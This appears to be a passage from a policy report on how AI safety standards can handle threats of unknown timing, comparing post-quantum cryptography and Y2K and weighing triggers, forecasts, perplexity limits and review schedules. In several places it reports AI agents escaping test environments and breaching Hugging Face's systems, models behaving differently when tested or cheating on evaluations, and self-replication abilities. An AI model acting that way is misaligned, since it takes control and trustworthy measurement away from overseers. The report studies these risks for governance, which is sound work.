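Cryptographers have begun to connect this result with lattices. In a footnote, the Cryptography Incident Review Group distinguishes Anthropic's quantum attack from attacks that use the refutation to solve structured-lattice problems in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at the cryptographer Nigel Smart's prompting, derives one such attack. The derivation starts with secrets made only of zeros and ones and relies on theorems from recent preprints.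 The text presents it for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack, and the method would start to help only at "astronomical" sizes.

However, cryptographers expect Anthropic's attack to improve, though it is unclear whether it will ever become practical. The Review Group recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods far more easily than the new ones. It also wants organisations to combine methods that rest on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a method quickly. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advised those already using the new standards to change nothing for now, since a rushed replacement could introduce mistakes. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and asked organisations to adopt them faster.

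NIST could have been more cautious in 2022. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking at the time why NIST did not accept larger keys in return for lattices with less structure, and never getting a fully convincing answer. Scott Aaronson is a theorist of quantum computing, not a cryptographer, and he wrote this just before Anthropic released its papers. The Review Group's assessment gives his criticism some support, because Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. But larger keys would have meant more data to send and store, and might have slowed adoption of the standards. NIST did hedge its choice. One of its three 2024 standards uses no lattices, and in 2025 it chose a backup method for agreeing keys, based on error-correcting codes.

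### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem was a threat with an exact, known date. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many programs would have read "00" as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. Some users had faced the problem even earlier, because a bank that sold a 30-year mortgage in 1970 had to calculate a date in 2000.

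Standards for the year 2000 computer problem existed in time but had little effect at first. In 1988 ISO published ISO 8601, a standard for writing dates with four-digit years, but it still let users shorten years to two digits by agreement. Most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. In 1997 the British Standards Institution published a short definition of product readiness that buyers could put straight into a contract. It required, for example, that dates work the same way before, during and after 2000, and that programs treat 2000 as a leap year.

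The repairs succeeded, in that very few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more, and people still argue about how much of that was necessary. Countries that had spent far less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. But they may have benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers, and nobody can count the failures that were prevented. The standards probably deserve only modest credit, since most of the work was finding and rewriting old code. Organisations knew the date and the remedy but still left most of the work to the last five years, which is discouraging for efforts to prepare for threats from AI.

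### What carries over to AI

A proof showed that a large enough quantum computer would break RSA, so the only open question was when one would exist. For most AI catastrophes, the causal link is still disputed, and the laboratory trial with novices did not settle it for biological misuse. Loss of control has been neither proved possible nor fully demonstrated. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where AI has already found real weaknesses, so a committee does not need a theory to show that it can.

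The quantum threat also had a single cause that engineers could measure, although the size of machine required kept falling. AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and METR's time horizon does not show when any one of them becomes possible. A committee could define a separate test for each, but it would have to do so before knowing which mattered most.

The largest difference from the cryptography precedent may be the remedy. Someone who replaces RSA with a new method can keep doing the same things, with somewhat larger keys. But a developer can't replace a powerful general-purpose model with an equally useful one that has no dangerous abilities, because the same skill in programming or biology can be used to help or to harm. There is also no agreed technical fix for loss of control. For some routes to catastrophe, the remedy is outside AI, in better cryptography or more secure software,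 and the precedent applies almost directly to those.

Researchers could also attack NIST's candidates for years before any quantum computer existed, because the candidates did not change. AI models keep changing, so a safeguard that passes every test on the models of 2027 can fail on those of 2032. The November results narrow this difference a little, since they show that AI can also improve attacks on a fixed mathematical target. A public contest might still work for safeguards if the organisers repeated it with each new generation of models.

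### Anticipating the need for standards

NIST could act early because it already employed cryptographers who followed quantum computing. In *Mediating and catalysing innovation* (2016), Charles Featherston, Jae-Yun Ho, Laure Brévignon-Dodin and Eoin O'Sullivan proposed a more systematic framework for anticipating which standards an emerging technology will need. It builds on roadmapping, in which experts chart how a technology, its products and its markets may develop. The experts then ask what kinds of standards each stage will require and who should write them. Standards for terms and measurement usually have to come before standards for performance or safety.

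That ordering is useful for AI because a committee can't set a limit on how much a model may help an attacker until people agree on how to measure the help. The draft that NIST published in November is about that measurement. But Featherston and colleagues mainly wanted to help innovations succeed. Their framework organises expert judgement about what an industry will need, and has no record of scored predictions. The roadmap could easily omit a danger that has no market.

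Standards bodies have groups that monitor new technology. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, has an advisory group on emerging technology and innovation (JETI) that studies trends and suggests new areas of work. IEC's Market Strategy Board publishes white papers on new technologies. In Europe, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs a programme with CEN and CENELEC called Putting Science into Standards, which brings researchers and standards experts together on a different subject each year.

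The best evidence that such groups have any effect comes from quantum technology. The European programme held a workshop on it in 2019, CEN and CENELEC set up a focus group in 2020, and a full committee followed in 2023. IEC's board published a white paper on quantum information technology in 2021, and ISO and IEC created a joint committee on quantum technologies in 2024. Governments were spending heavily on the field in those years, so the committees might have formed anyway. A new committee is also weaker evidence than a particular standard whose requirements changed because of a warning.

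The European sequence took four years from workshop to committee. If a similar group identified a new danger from AI in December 2026 and moved at the same speed, a committee would begin work at the end of 2030. If that committee took the full three years that ISO normally allows, its standard would appear at the end of 2033.

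## How can a standard deal with a threat whose date is unknown?

A standard can be useful even if nobody knows when the danger will arrive. It can describe future dangers in general terms, require developers to forecast them, specify triggers that bring requirements into force, or set dates for its own revision. Companies, governments and standards bodies have tried all of these designs on frontier AI. Each still requires some judgement about the future, though usually an easier one than predicting the date of a catastrophe.

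### Describing dangers in general terms

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in January 2023 after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under the framework, organisations should track unanticipated risks as well as known ones, and have procedures for responding to previously unrecognised ones. If catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage those risks.

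None of this advice goes out of date when AI improves faster than expected. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so two developers could follow the framework, look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions about releasing a model. The framework also bases estimates of likelihood partly on past uses of similar systems and on incident reports, neither of which is available to a developer facing an unprecedented danger.

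The references to catastrophe followed requests from outside NIST. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) summarises its author's comment to NIST on the framework's first draft. The author wanted the framework to make unlikely but severe events central, such as cyberattacks on AI systems that support decisions in energy, transport and health care, and AI that writes code for cyberweapons. Four years later, LEAP's expert panel named similar causes when asked what was most likely to produce an AI disaster. The author had identified them before ChatGPT existed, without giving a date or a probability.

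General principles are of limited use to engineers, and NIST itself saw a need to turn its principles on catastrophic risk into practical guidance. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley set out to provide this in a paper they first released in 2022. They recommended, for example, that developers consider how people might misuse a system as well as its intended purpose, and that impact assessments cover factors that could lead to catastrophe.

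In June 2026, INCITS began a project titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI says it will cover the whole process of managing those risks. The word "unique" may narrow the project too much, because a power company could cause a disaster with ordinary AI.

China's TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, has been more specific than NIST about the worst outcomes. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and proposed five grades of risk, based on a system's intelligence, its setting and the scale of its use. Neither NIST's framework nor its 2024 supplement on generative AI, which names 12 risks, lists loss of control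 as a separate danger. The framework does advise organisations to be able to override or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Naming a danger in a standard gives later committees a subject to work on and makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Courts may also consider the warning, but usually only after an accident, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

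### Requiring developers to forecast

A standard-setting body can also pass the forecasting to the companies that know most about future models. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does this. It applies to providers of the most capable models who choose to sign the code.

Each signatory must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger that it describes mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the company's model has not yet reached. The signatory then estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and what safeguards each tier would require.

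The Code therefore needs no official forecast. A company that expects to reach a dangerous tier in 2028 has to say in advance what it would do, and if its plans change, it can change the date without waiting for a committee. The estimates could also build up the track record that is missing for AI risk. Suppose five companies each give an 80% range for the date they will reach each of four tiers. If the companies are well calibrated, about 16 of the 20 ranges should contain the true date. If the forecasts were independent, well-calibrated companies would have less than one chance in 300 of getting ten or fewer right. But a general acceleration in AI would make many of the forecasts wrong together, so such a result would be weaker evidence of poor calibration than that figure suggests.

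Outsiders may never see these estimates. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their full frameworks, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information from the summary, which could well include the expected date of a new model.

Some signatories have published broader forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel laureate in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. A month later, Google DeepMind called it plausible that AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. Neither statement concerns a particular risk tier. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is closer to a forecast for a tier, because OpenAI classifies fully automated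 AI research as a critical danger in its safety framework. However, companies tend to announce ambitious goals, and OpenAI did not present this date as an estimate.

Companies also have reasons to bias their forecasts, since an early date may impress investors and a late one postpones expensive safeguards. And because each company forecasts only its own models, no forecast would cover a danger that arises when many companies' systems interact.

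### Thresholds in company frameworks and California law

A standard can use a trigger instead of a date, so that a requirement applies once AI reaches a stated level of ability, whenever that happens. Several AI developers have written triggers into their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Testers can check for that ability by giving novices a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

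The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model with "high" capability could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing such a model. A model with "critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards even during development.

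*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank CFG, reports that American nuclear operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. With about 94 reactors in the country, that would allow roughly one such accident a century. Engineers can estimate this risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no comparable way to estimate how likely anyone is to do harm with a model, so their thresholds describe only what the model can do. The study describes both these thresholds and the actions that follow from them as loosely defined.

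They also point out that other industries often introduced risk thresholds only after a disaster. The United States adopted safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, before any such catastrophe. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

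Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they incorporate national and international standards. INCITS or ISO could therefore influence developers without further legislation. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of $500 million.

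SB 53 has its own trigger, since it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold already looks out of date. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, adds that many used far less and that the figure is for a single training run. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models might still qualify. Any that did not would fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however capable they were.

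Caputo (2025) had already noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in several countries were assuming AI would improve mainly because developers used ever more computing power in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. But developers were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training convert computing power into ability at different rates. The same amount of computing power can therefore produce models with different levels of danger. The advantage of measuring computing power is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until training is at least partly done.

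### How far below the danger should a trigger be?

A trigger set exactly at the danger level would be too late, because people need time to respond. If D is the level at which an ability becomes dangerous, R is the response time in months and d is the ability's doubling time, the trigger T has to be no higher than:

T = D / 2^(R/d)

With a response time of 36 months, an ability that doubles every four months grows 512-fold before the requirement takes effect. One that doubles every seven months, roughly the long-run trend in METR's time horizon, grows about 35-fold. The table shows how much this safety margin depends on the response time.

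| Response time | Margin if the ability doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (a committee has already written and approved the text) | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 9 months (ISO's shortest route) | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 36 months (ISO's normal limit) | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 55 months (the AI Act's delayed rules) | 13,800-fold | 230-fold |

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. If the response takes 36 months, the trigger for starting it would be tasks of about 57 hours at the slower rate and just under four hours at the faster one. METR's original test could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it could not show when models reached the 57-hour trigger. Leading models passed four hours in late 2025, so a committee that believed in the faster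 rate would already be a year late in starting its response.

If the committee assumes the wrong growth rate, the requirement will take effect too late or too early. If it allows a 35-fold margin and the ability turns out to double every four months, the danger arrives after 21 months and the requirement takes effect 15 months after that. If it allows a 512-fold margin and the ability doubles every seven months, the requirement is ready 27 months early. The growth rate can also change after the margin is set. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index of capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A margin meant to last 36 months at the old pace would have lasted about 19 months at the new one.

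The gap between tests adds to the response time. If evaluators test models every six months, an ability could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. A 36-month response time then becomes 42 months, and the margins rise to about 1,450-fold and 64-fold.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used a much smaller margin. The company planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and to set its warning thresholds sixfold below the level of concern. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last about nine months. That might be long enough for a company to improve its safeguards, but a standard that took three years to develop would need a 1,000-fold margin.

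Writing the requirement in advance therefore helps more than refining the forecast. If the response takes 36 months, someone who expects a four-month doubling time wants a margin 14 times as large as someone who expects seven months. If it takes six months, the larger margin is less than 1.6 times the smaller, and the committee could use the larger one. This works only if the committee knows years ahead which safeguard to require and companies can install it in six months.

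### False alarms, missed alarms and gaming

The larger the margin, the more often a trigger will fire for models that are not dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. The later laboratory trial with novices suggests that the alarm may have been premature, although the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The safeguards were inexpensive enough for Anthropic to apply despite the uncertainty. If the same alarm had required every developer to stop work for a year, a false alarm would have been very expensive and would have given companies a strong reason to dispute the next one.

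A trigger can also fail to fire because the test is poor. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below 57 hours depending on how METR treated cheating, so that choice would have determined whether a trigger set at 57 hours fired. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved rapidly. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase.

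Developers can exploit a trigger too. A company might keep a model's training just below a computing threshold, or stop testing before it finds the ability that would bring in new duties. Outside evaluators could catch some of this, but only if they can report what they see. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic contained redactions, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, which might be enough for a trigger. It had also negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because evidence can be ambiguous, a trigger needs either a measurement that is clearly above or below the threshold or a person with the authority to decide.

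### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI proposed a new kind of trigger in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. The figures that OpenAI published are logarithms of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

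Here N is the number of tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

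Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a score of around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's call for "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development", which developers would not pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

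Unlike a trigger that only starts a committee's work, a limit of this kind makes developers wait until the safeguards are ready. The response time therefore hardly matters, and the margin need only cover measurement errors and the progress made during a single training run. This matters because progress can speed up sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's own figures that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a model at 0.8 would reach 0.7 in under eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old rate.

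Suppose a committee wanted 36 months' warning before models reached a score of 0.7. At the old rate of improvement, it could have set the alarm at about 0.77. At the new rate, it would have to set the alarm at 1.17, which is worse than GPT-3.5's score in 2022, so no useful warning of that length is possible if the recent rate continues. It may not continue, since the estimate rests on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the acceleration is probably real, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

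Critics quickly found problems with comparing companies' scores. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 800 before dividing by the number of tokens. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80, and the other splits it into 1,250 and scores 0.64. Only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.7. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this particular distortion.

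Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI used code from its private codebase, which other companies do not have. If OpenAI published that code as a shared test, developers could train their models on it, and the scores would become much less informative. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and run the test itself, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

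On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. The table gives the figures Faisal reports for OpenAI's models. The capability score, where higher is better, comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

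| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Most of the gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also find better training methods while they waited, and then advance quickly once the limit ended. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, made a similar argument and thought a company could easily worsen its perplexity while losing little of the ability it cared about. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would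 be even easier to game.

Kaplan's criticism is convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Kaplan would use a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside auditors work inside the companies.

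These measures would need generous margins too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI itself leads. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If a standard had set its trigger at 10%, Anthropic would have gone from well below it to well above it in six months, while ISO's shortest route takes about nine months.

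A committee can avoid forecasting the date by setting a trigger, but it still has to forecast how the trigger's measurement relates to the danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Developers must also be willing to stop. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Both companies acted without a standard, which suggests they might accept one that also applied to their competitors. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier to accept than an open-ended limit.

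### Scheduling revisions

A committee that is unsure of its forecasts can set a date to review its standard. NIST planned a formal review of its framework by 2028 and has already begun an update. Signatories of the EU Code and large developers covered by SB 53 must reassess their own frameworks at least once a year. Under SB 53, developers must also publish and explain any significant change within 30 days.

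These intervals suit frontier AI better than the five years that ISO allows between reviews. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 30,000-fold in five years. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about threefold in a year and 380-fold in five. A mistake also remains in a standard after a review until the committee revises the text. If an ISO committee waited the full five years and then took three years to finish the revision, the mistake could remain for eight years.

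Legislators and committees can speed up revision by delegating it. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an obvious candidate for revision, but only the legislature can change it. The European Union went further and lets the Commission make some changes itself. The AI Act as adopted presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can change that number or add other measures, and its decision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

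ISO has delegated updates for decades in less contentious fields. A maintenance agency for ISO 3166, the standard for country codes, can add a code without reopening the whole text. It gave South Sudan one in August 2011, a month after the country became independent. A standard for frontier AI could similarly have a stable main text and a list of tests and thresholds that a small group kept up to date. But the country-code agency largely follows decisions made at the United Nations, while a group that set danger thresholds for AI would have to make the difficult decisions itself, and its choices could cost companies billions of dollars. ISO's members might not agree to delegate so much power, and those who did would want safeguards against capture by the industry.

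An expiry clause goes further than a review date because the text lapses unless someone renews it. ISO uses one for publicly available specifications, which need less agreement than full standards. They last three years, and the committee can extend them once for up to three more. After that, it must turn them into another kind of document or withdraw them. An expiry clause prevents an outdated rule from staying in force because nobody reviewed it, and members may accept an untested requirement more readily if they know it is temporary.

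An expiry date is risky for a standard that protects against a rare catastrophe. The American law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government funding, even though the threat remained, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. A safeguard against something that has never happened would have even fewer defenders when it came up for renewal, and each year without a catastrophe would look like evidence that it was unnecessary. A committee could reduce this risk by letting the thresholds expire but keeping the duty to test for dangerous abilities in force.

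### How much each design depends on the forecast

Like robust decision-making, all four designs let a standards body act before anyone agrees on the threat's probability or date. They differ in what the body has to get right when it writes the standard.

| Design | What the authors must judge correctly | What happens if AI advances faster than they expected |
|---|---|---|
| General description | The broad kind of danger | The text still applies, but companies may disagree about what it requires |
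| Developers' forecasts | Which dangers to ask about | Companies may not have safeguards ready, though they can revise their dates |
| Trigger that starts a response | The danger level, the growth rate and the response time | The requirement arrives late |
| Limit at which developers wait | The danger level | The limit holds if developers respect it |
| Scheduled revision | How much AI can change between revisions | The old text stays in force until the next revision |

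A general description depends least on a correct forecast, but it also does least to change what a company does on a particular day. A trigger with a long response time depends most on the forecast, because errors in the growth rate compound over the whole period. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, described commitments based on thresholds as compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. This is true of beliefs about when the threat will arrive. But Open Philanthropy added that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and it warned in the same document that evaluations of AI's abilities were not on track for the role people expected of them.

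The designs can also be combined to offset one another's weaknesses. The INCITS committee, for example, could describe the dangers broadly, require developers to test for them and report expected dates, and set thresholds that a smaller group would review every six months. It could draft stricter requirements now and have them take effect only when a model crosses a threshold. Such a standard would still work if the forecast date of a threat were wrong by several years. It would work much less well against a danger that nobody had designed a test for.

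## Who could supply standard-setting bodies with forecasts?

All of these designs still rely on someone's judgement about where AI is heading. The experts on a standards committee usually have other full-time jobs, and they are there because they know the subject, not because they are good at prediction. A committee would therefore probably have to get its forecasts from outside. A supplier would need five things:

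- Access to unreleased models and developers' internal data, since the public sees a new model only some time after its developer does.
- Skill in both AI and forecasting.
- Independence from anyone who gains or loses by the answer.
- Regular publication, with scores for earlier forecasts, so that a committee can judge how far to trust the next one.
- A route by which a forecast can change a draft.

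No existing organisation has all five.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical evidence than most outsiders. It tested over 30 frontier systems in its first two years, some of them before release. At first it shared the results mainly with government and AI companies, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. One of the main trends is that models' 50% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimates that this time horizon doubles every eight months or faster.

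The institute warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". A committee could extend the trend itself, but the result would depend heavily on how far the true doubling time is below eight months. If task length starts at one hour in mid-2025 and doubles every eight months, it reaches about 2,400 hours by the end of 2032, a little more than a working year. If it doubles every six months, it reaches about 33,000 hours, or 16 working years.

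The institute makes no predictions, so nobody can score it. It could easily change this by including in each edition a range for the figures it expects to report in the next. For example, the eight-month rate implies tasks of just under five hours at the end of 2026, and new tests could soon show whether that was right. The institute plans regular editions and has already repeated at least one measurement. Open models' lag in cybersecurity, now four to seven months, was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's home page.

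Even a good forecast of AI's abilities does not predict how much harm AI will cause. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% succeed without AI, this means that 54% succeed with it.) But the later laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI. A committee that treated the first result as a forecast of biological attacks would have overlooked how hard the practical work is.

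The institute also has limited access to models, which it queries through the developer's interface and often cannot retrain to bring out hidden abilities. It does not always give a model as much computing power as a determined attacker might. It therefore warns that it may underestimate what models can do. It relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and it has a research partnership with one of them, Google DeepMind. It is part of a government department that promotes the UK's AI industry.

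According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government intends to use the trends report to inform policy and guide its work with developers. The factsheet does not list standards bodies as users, but the institute's evidence could reach them indirectly, through best practice that the institute plans to develop and that may later become standards.

Another British agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), does look ahead, though not very far. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects threats up to 2028. In NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency's head warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An ISO committee that started now might still be drafting its standard when that period ended. To score the warning, someone would also have to decide how much of an attack AI must carry out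 for the attack to count as "AI-powered".

### The European Union's Scientific Panel

Unlike the UK institute, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to frontier models. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which began work in June. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest rules. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model.

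The panel does not seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no alert, and a news search found none. But the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The answers could give the panel data that few other outsiders have.

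An alert is a poor way to deliver a six-year forecast because it has to concern a particular model, and the models of 2032 don't exist yet. It would work better if a committee had already drafted a requirement that took effect when a model crossed a set threshold. If the test results were ambiguous, the panel would be a suitable body to decide whether a model had crossed it.

The power to ask developers for information does not guarantee reliable answers. In November, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including ones about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

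The panel's evidence may reach a draft standard most directly through a separate body, the Act's Advisory Forum. CEN and CENELEC, which write Europe's standards, are permanent members of the forum, and the Commission has to consult it when preparing a request for standards. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the forum an overview of AI's capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research. The chair and vice-chair of the Scientific Panel also discussed how the two bodies might work together. If the AI Office added a forecast to its overview, CEN and CENELEC would receive it at the same time as the evidence.

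### International scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report already contains forecasts, but its pilot study forecasts AI progress rather than harm, and the OECD's scenarios have no probabilities. The report relies mostly on published research, and a yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. For example, the February edition's reassurance about loss of control looked dated by the summer, after AI agents had escaped from test environments.

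The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed to serve in a personal capacity. The panel will report every year, and the UN has no power to review or approve its findings. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief on 21 September. The brief covers a breach over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published within about two months of the breach, far faster than any standards committee works, but it was responding to an incident that had already happened.

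The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but added that its uncertainty was not evidence that AI would stay controllable. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, listed three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A forecaster could use these as steps in a risk model and estimate a probability for each.

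Outsiders have measured ability better than the other two conditions. The AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on tests of self-replication, the ability to copy themselves onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. At that time, it had no evidence that models were trying to do this unprompted. Nobody has comparable figures over time for how often models pursue goals of their own, or for how many companies run agents without proper containment. A committee could do more about containment than about goals, because a standard can require ordinary security precautions, and the panel concluded that developers had overlooked basic ones in this case.

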